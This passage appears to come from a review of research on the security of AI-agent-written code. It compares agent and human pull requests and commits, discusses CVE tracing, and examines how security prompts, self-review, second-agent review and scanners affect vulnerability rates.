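In this example, the agent didn't make the project less secure, because the old line had the same problem. But the models received only added lines, so they would have counted the update as a new smell. The 38.9% is best read as the share of these pull requests with at least one line a strict reviewer would question.

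The models flagged 294 possible passwords and access keys, but only 74 were genuine, so a smell is not necessarily a real problem. People added 50 of the 74 (67.6%) and agents added 24. This doesn't show that people leak secrets more often, because the study doesn't report how many of the relevant lines each group wrote. Agents may also have had fewer real secrets to leak.

Only 96 of the 8,701 smells are of the kind discussed in the previous section, such as unencrypted connections, disabled certificate checks or weak encryption. Even in these cases, the added lines alone can't show whether the agent removed an existing protection.

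### Pull requests by agents and people

Kraishan compared pull requests by agents with pull requests by people. The agent group is the curated part of AIDev, with 33,596 pull requests to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The human group has 4,027 pull requests from 810 projects that agents also contributed to. Both groups date from December 2024 to July 2025.

The scan includes pull requests that added Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It searches the added lines for text patterns that indicate eight types of weakness, such as a password written into the code or a database query assembled from strings. The sizes in the last column cover all pull requests in each group, including those without code in these languages.

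| Written by | Pull requests scanned | With at least one match | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,225 | 4.6% | 52 |
| All five agents | 7,708 | 2.9% | |
| Cursor | 571 | 1.6% | 96 |
| Codex | 4,570 | 2.5% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 241 | 9.5% | 495 |

The odds of a match were 37% lower for agents' pull requests than for people's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = .003). Two types of weakness account for essentially all of it. Passwords and keys in the code appeared in 2.2% of human pull requests and 0.9% of agents' pull requests. Commands that run text as code appeared in 0.8% of human pull requests and 0.2% of agents'. Kraishan found no reliable difference for the other six types.

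The password result is based on only about 27 human pull requests. A text pattern can't distinguish a working password from a placeholder in an example, and most of the possible secrets that Sakib and colleagues examined weren't real. An early version of Kraishan's pattern for path traversal also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected the pattern.

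Patch size doesn't explain why agents did better, since their pull requests were somewhat larger than people's. Kraishan also compared matches per line within five size groups. Agents and people didn't differ in the four groups with smaller changes, and agents did slightly better in the group with the largest. Claude Code's high rate of 9.5% is harder to interpret because its pull requests are so much larger than everyone else's that the rate may reflect size more than the quality of the code.

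Kraishan acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for the type of task. Developers may give agents small, clearly specified jobs and write the login code themselves. That would make agents look safer even if they wrote less secure code than developers on the same task.

The projects in the two groups also overlap less than the description suggests. All the human pull requests come from 810 projects that also have agent contributions, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests come from those projects. Kraishan seems to have included the rest in the main comparison, because the reported confidence interval is as wide as one would expect if all 7,708 scanned agent pull requests were used. If so, most of the agent code probably comes from projects with no human code in the sample. Repeating the comparison within the 810 projects would be a simple improvement.

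Unlabelled agent code in the human group is less of a concern for this result, because if it resembles the labelled agent code, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

### Commits by people who use agents

*SWE-chat* has a better record of which code came from agents and which from people. The developers it covers installed Entire, a tool that logs their sessions with coding agents and records which committed lines came from the agent. The dataset first appeared in April 2026, and the September version covers 589 users and 707 projects. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code.

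The researchers divide the sessions into three groups. In 41.1%, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which they call vibe coding. In 33.9%, the agent and the user both contributed. In the remaining 25.0%, the user wrote all the code and the agent only answered questions, helped with debugging or ran Git commands. They ran Semgrep on the project before and after each commit:

| Who wrote the code | New findings per 1,000 added lines | Fixed findings per 1,000 added lines |
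|---|---|---|
| User only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| User and agent | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent (over 99%) | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| All commits | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Code that agents wrote alone had about 3.8 times as many new findings per line as code that users wrote alone. The researchers conclude that vibe-coded code is substantially less safe.

The last row of the table gives a reason for doubt, because the overall rate of 0.13 is barely above the rate for users alone. If it covers the same commits as the other three rows, agent-only commits can contain at most about 6% of all added lines, even after allowing for rounding. By the same reasoning, the fixed findings imply that commits by users alone contain at least half the lines. A quarter of the sessions would then have produced at least half the code, supposedly all written by hand, while the 41% in which agents wrote everything would have produced very little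 of it.

People who use coding agents are unlikely to type that much themselves. More plausibly, the user-only commits include large amounts of generated files, copied libraries or data, which Entire credits to the user because no agent wrote them in a logged session. Such lines would seldom trigger a Semgrep rule, so they would lower the human rate for reasons unrelated to how safely people write code. The paper doesn't give the number of lines in each group, which would settle the question. A count of affected commits, or a rate that excludes very large commits, would also be more informative.

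The comparison doesn't adjust for the type of task or the size of the commit either. The researchers adjusted for what users had asked for and the kind of project when they compared the cost of the three ways of working, but they report no such adjustment for security. If users tend to leave build files to the agent, the rule about changeable version tags, which produces a third of the findings, would widen the gap by itself.

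Few of the projects have enough data to make comparisons within a single project. *Between the Commits* (2026) reports a median of eight sessions per project across the 205 projects in the first release. In the current version, about 16% of all sessions come from Entire's own repository.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

Kraishan counts pull requests with at least one match, while *SWE-chat* counts findings per line. Kraishan's patterns would miss most of what *SWE-chat* reports. They don't cover build files, so they can't detect changeable version tags, and they match unsafe paths only where the code opens a file. Those two kinds of finding make up nearly half of the *SWE-chat* total.

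The two studies also cover different agents. Most of Kraishan's agent code comes from Codex in 2025, and most of the *SWE-chat* sessions used Claude Code in 2026. Kraishan's small sample of Claude Code pull requests had twice the human rate, so the two studies' results differ less for Claude Code than for agents in general.

But the difference in tasks may matter more than any of this, and neither study controls for it. Khosravani and Mockus found that in projects where Claude Code committed directly, 55.4% of its commits had messages that mention fixing a bug, about 1.3 times the rate for people in the same projects. Fixing a bug usually offers fewer chances to introduce a vulnerability than writing a new login page, as the SWE-bench scans suggest.

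Khosravani and Mockus also compared general defects. Maintainers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, about a third less often than they reverted people's. For all three agents in the study, bug fixes followed agent commits less often than expected by chance. This is some evidence that agents don't write generally worse code in these projects, but it is little evidence about security, because a flaw such as a missing permission check can go unnoticed for years, and maintainers don't revert commits for flaws they haven't noticed.

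*How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) describes a planned before-and-after scan of pull requests by people, agents and simpler bots in the same projects. The study will adjust for the number of files, lines and commits, and for differences between projects, but not for the type of task. It will scan only pull requests that mention security, so the results won't apply to routine changes.

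Statistical adjustment can't fully account for developers' reasons for choosing an agent, because the data rarely include them. In a stronger study, maintainers would list the changes they want, randomly assign each one to a person or an agent, and scan both sets of patches. With weaknesses in only 1% or 2% of changes, the study would need thousands of tasks. Limiting it to changes that handle untrusted input would make it more manageable.

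### How much does review remove?

Scanning merged code has the advantage of showing what remains after review, but there is little evidence that reviewers remove many weaknesses. Semgrep flagged a similar share of Copilot's merged security-related pull requests (13 of 110) and its rejected ones (15 of 103). Hasan and colleagues also found no clear difference between merged and rejected changes, although they had deliberately chosen changes that nobody had discussed. Reviewers and automated tools reported only 14 of the 74 genuine secrets in the study by Sakib and colleagues before the code was merged.

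Reviewers might still catch a serious problem that scanners can't detect, such as a missing permission check, and ask for a correction before the code is merged. A scan of the merged code would miss both the problem and the correction.

### Tracing published CVEs back to agents

Scanner warnings are weaker evidence than confirmed vulnerabilities, so a group at Georgia Tech starts from public security advisories. Its software, described in Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, takes the commit that fixed a vulnerability, uses the project's history to find the commit that introduced the faulty lines, and checks that commit for an AI tool's signature. It then uses a small language model to check whether the commit caused the vulnerability. This tracing is error-prone because the lines that a fix changes aren't always the ones that created the flaw, according to *Can Agentic Code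 Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026). From 46,831 advisories, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 vulnerabilities linked to AI tools between May 2025 and 24 March 2026, 43 of them of high or critical severity. The monthly number rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

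These counts don't show how often agents introduce vulnerabilities, because they aren't divided by the number of changes agents made, which is also rising fast. In the data from Liu and colleagues, agent commits rose from 79,986 in one three-month period to 147,979 in the most recent one, so the count of vulnerabilities would probably grow even if each commit were as safe as before. A single project can also cause a jump in the count. Five of the ten most recent entries on the Radar page concern OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that was attracting many security reports at the time.

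Dividing the 78 by all 46,831 advisories would be just as misleading, because only 24% of the advisories have a fix that the software can trace, and many agents leave no signature. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count is a lower bound and that the other cases weren't necessarily the work of people. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely vibe-coded, but his group could confirm agent involvement in only about 20. Extrapolating from projects like OpenClaw, he estimates that the real total is five to ten times the detected one. Even an exact total would not give a rate without a denominator.

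## Security instructions and self-review

An agent might write vulnerable code because it can't write safer code, or because nobody asked it to. Several teams have tested this by adding security instructions to the same tasks. The table gives the rates before and after the instructions were added. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Test | Instruction added | Functional | Secure | Vulnerable share of working |
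|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSCBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | reminder | 89.1% → 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 72% → 47% |
| LSCBench, GLM-5.3 | reminder | 87.1% → 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 76% → 56% |
| LSCBench, Qwen3.8-Max | reminder | 89.3% → 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 75% → 59% |
| LSCBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | reminder | 73.6% → 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 76% → 73% |
| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | name likely weaknesses first | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% | 79% → 71% |
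| SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet | exact weakness type | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% | 79% → 73% |
| CASE-Bench, six models, single calls | reminder | 56.9% → 55.1% | 12.6% → 13.9% | 78% → 75% |

### One sentence on LSCBench

Wu and colleagues added one sentence to all 450 task descriptions, asking for code that works and is "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". This reminder raised the number of working and secure solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol from 111 to 208, which suggests that much of the problem for this model was the lack of an explicit request for security. In the main experiment, which had no reminder, at least one of the six models produced a working and secure solution for only 198 tasks. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol therefore secured at least 10 tasks that no model had secured before.

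Most tasks still had no secure solution. Wu and colleagues infer that the models lack knowledge of secure coding, but that is probably only part of the reason. With the reminder, the three models that improved reached secure pass rates of about 50% on memory safety, file paths and unsafe loading of stored data. Their rates stayed low on information exposure and on server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes the server fetch something it shouldn't. A model could understand this type of attack and still not know which files the project's owners want to allow, as in the LocalAI task.

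### Naming the weakness

The SusVibes experiment used a different baseline, in which ordinary requests already included a security reminder. It therefore tests whether more specific help adds anything to that reminder, but it can't show the effect of the reminder itself.

In one version, Zhao and colleagues gave the agent a list of all the weakness types in the benchmark. The agent had to pick the most relevant ones, save them to a file, and write the feature with those risks in mind. In the other version, the prompt named the exact type. These changes raised the number of secure solutions by five and six respectively, out of 186, which is about the size of the uncertainty Endor Labs found when it reran SusVibes.

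The agent that picked the weakness types itself also produced 13 fewer working solutions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it concentrated on security and neglected other requirements. It picked 7.2 types per task, while the average task has 1.1. Identifying a risk was evidently not enough to prevent it, since the agent's picks included 56% of the relevant types even where its code worked but was vulnerable, compared with 67% where the code was secure.

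Naming the vulnerability type also helps more with some flaws than with others. "Path traversal" would almost identify the missing check in the album importer. An agent working on OpenEMR would know from "missing authorization" to check a permission, but not which one.

### Instructions about existing code

The ETH Zurich researchers tested three instructions in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. One told agents to follow the project's structure and style, one told them to be careful not to bring in bugs from existing code, and one told them to follow security best practices. In the C and C++ projects, these instructions changed the gap between repositories with secure and insecure related code:

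| Instruction | Gap across the five agents, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 |
| Follow the existing style | 39 to 55 |
| Be careful, or follow security practice | 11 to 32 |

A general security instruction and a warning about existing code each reduced how much the models copied insecure code from the repository, but neither stopped it. The security instruction raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol's code resisted the exploit from 91% to 100% in secure repositories and from 42% to 68% in insecure ones. This instruction narrowed the gap between secure and insecure repositories more than the warning did for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, while the warning worked better for the two GPT models.

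In the web services, the instruction to match the project's style made secure neighbours more helpful and insecure neighbours more harmful. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. It is normal for a prompt to ask for this, so the effect could matter a lot in a project with old flaws.

Compared with the style instruction, the warning about existing code reduced both the harm from insecure neighbouring code and the benefit from secure neighbouring code. The researchers conclude that caution makes agents rely less on all existing code, rather than helping them filter out its flaws. Compared with no instruction, the warning removed the harm for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the warning also told agents where to find the other services, so it may have led some to read code they would otherwise have ignored.

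The security instruction substantially improved web services that all three agents wrote without any neighbours. When the agents also received the style instruction, insecure neighbours still did some harm, while secure neighbours added little or nothing.

### Why the gains differ

On CASE-Bench, a security reminder raised the secure pass rate by only 1.3 points. Yu and colleagues found that it also lowered the functional pass rate by making some solutions reject legitimate input. On RealSec-bench, security prompts brought no significant overall gain. Wang and colleagues report that security guidelines helped DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's functional pass rate fell from 16.2% to 9.5%.

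The type of weakness matters, because on LSCBench the same models with the same reminder did well on some types and badly on others. But it doesn't explain the small gain on CASE-Bench. Memory safety, where the reminded models did well on LSCBench, accounts for 65 of the 145 CASE-Bench tasks and only 24 of LSCBench's 150 vulnerabilities. If the type of weakness were the explanation, the gain on CASE-Bench should have been fairly large.

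The reminder's effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost nothing from it, even though it was tested on the same tasks and in the same harness as GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Newer models may respond better in general, since the large gains come from models released in 2026 and Wang and colleagues used older ones. However, none of these experiments gave an old and a new model the same tasks with and without a reminder. The CASE-Bench models also worked in single calls, so they couldn't explore the project or test an added check.

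Another reason could be that the task descriptions differ in detail. LSCBench's function-scale descriptions run to about 250 lines, while SusVibes requests resemble GitHub issues. A detailed description may let an agent add protections without breaking the feature, which would explain why the functional rates on LSCBench hardly moved. Nobody has varied the level of detail alone. Comparing the reminder's effect on LSCBench's function and repository tasks would be a partial test, since the repository descriptions are much less detailed.

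### Longer lists of requirements

More detailed security instructions can reduce the number of vulnerable solutions without producing more secure ones. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) compares explicit security requirements with no reminder on BaxBench's web-server tasks. These counts are worked out from the reported percentages:

| How the code was written | Working | Working and secure | Working but vulnerable |
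|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 26 → 21 | 17 → 18 | 9 → 3 |
| Agent, FastAPI framework | 23 → 18 | 16 → 15 | 7 → 3 |
| Agent, Flask framework | 24 → 19 | 18 → 16 | 6 → 3 |

The secure share of working solutions rose in all three rows, for instance from 70% to 83% for the agent using FastAPI, but it rose because fewer solutions worked. That can still be a good trade-off, since a developer is more likely to notice a broken feature than a hidden vulnerability. The experiment is too small to show more than a tendency.

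A longer instruction can also shift risk from an application's own code to the outside packages it uses. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), two coding tools built 400 web applications, some of them with a paragraph of requirements based on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The paragraph cut scanner findings by about a third and nearly halved the serious ones in the applications' own code. It also roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications declared and increased the number with serious known vulnerabilities. The researchers didn't check which findings an attacker could exploit.

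*The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (2026) reports that a general request for security helped only modestly and inconsistently when models wrote login code, while a prompt based on NIST's requirements helped every model. The score counted protections such as account lockouts, so a prompt that listed protections probably had an advantage.

### Agents reviewing their own code

In the ETH Zurich study, agents identified 69.9% of their own flaws when asked only whether their code contained any bugs. The question didn't mention security. Claude Opus 5.5 found the flaw in 64.2% of its vulnerable solutions, GLM 5.3 in 69.7% and GPT-6 Astra in 75.8%.

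These rates are a good reason to add a separate review step. If 60 of 100 working solutions were vulnerable, and an agent found 70% of the flaws and correctly repaired every one it found, 18 vulnerable solutions would remain. That figure is a best case, because the researchers didn't ask the agents to make the repairs.

The 69.9% figure may also be too high for other code. All the flaws concern memory safety, and the researchers chose tasks where the repository contained enough information to identify the flaw. An agent would probably find a smaller share of missing permission checks. The researchers asked only about vulnerable solutions, so they could not measure false alarms, which could lead an agent to break secure code by trying to repair it.

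Having the agent do more of its usual checking is unlikely to have the same effect. On LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps of the five models in Claude Code and secured the most tasks. For most models, secure solutions took about as many steps as vulnerable ones. A useful review has to look for something that the agent didn't test while writing the code.

### Review by a second agent

None of these experiments measures both missed flaws and false alarms for a second agent reviewing another agent's patches. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* comes closest with SecPRBench, a set of 265 historical changes that introduced vulnerabilities in nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The reviewing agent gets the change, its commit message and the repository, but no hint that anything is wrong. A language model then judges whether any of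 the agent's findings explains the actual cause of the flaw.

The eight models missed between 21.9% and 67.5% of the flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three quarters, with no statistically significant difference between them. These four found about half of the flaws that few other models found, while the other four found at most a fifth.

In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. One change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, made a function expect a different kind of table number. A caller that the change hadn't touched still passed the old kind, so the program could access the wrong table. A general warning about bounds at that call would point to the right place, but adding a bounds check might not fix the flaw.

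The benchmark doesn't give a general false-alarm rate, because a finding that doesn't match the known flaw may describe another real one. The agents also reviewed repaired versions of the changes, and the judge never ruled that the original flaw was still present. This is mostly evidence that the judge works. The agents often wrote nearly the same finding for the repaired version as for the vulnerable one, and the judge rejected it because the flaw was gone. A developer without such a judge would have to investigate each of those findings.

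Security harnesses had mixed effects. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the same model in ordinary Codex, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness found 7.7 points more on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and gave developers more findings to read.

These rates may not carry over to agents' patches. People wrote and merged the original changes without noticing the flaws, so these flaws may be harder to find than an agent's typical mistakes. The results also provide little evidence about permission checks in web applications, because all nine projects use C, C++ or Rust.

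Using a different model as the reviewer might help, since models have different blind spots. Together, the eight reviewers found 242 of the 265 flaws, while the best one alone found 207. Wu and colleagues make a similar argument from LSCBench, where the six models together secured 198 tasks without a reminder and the best single model secured 113. But each model had only one attempt per task, so a second attempt by the same model might have produced some of that gain. The LSCBench result is also about writing secure code, which is a different skill from finding flaws in somebody else's.

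### Review by a scanner

Scanners are cheaper, but they do worse on code that models write than on the original flaws. On the historical versions of the CASE-Bench projects, the static analysis by Yu and colleagues missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the repaired ones. On the models' working code, it missed 40% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 27% of those that resisted the exploit, though some of that 27% may contain vulnerabilities that the exploit doesn't trigger. The higher miss rate suggests that a scanner's performance on known CVEs is a poor basis for choosing it, because a model can make the same mistake in a form that the scanner's rules don't cover.
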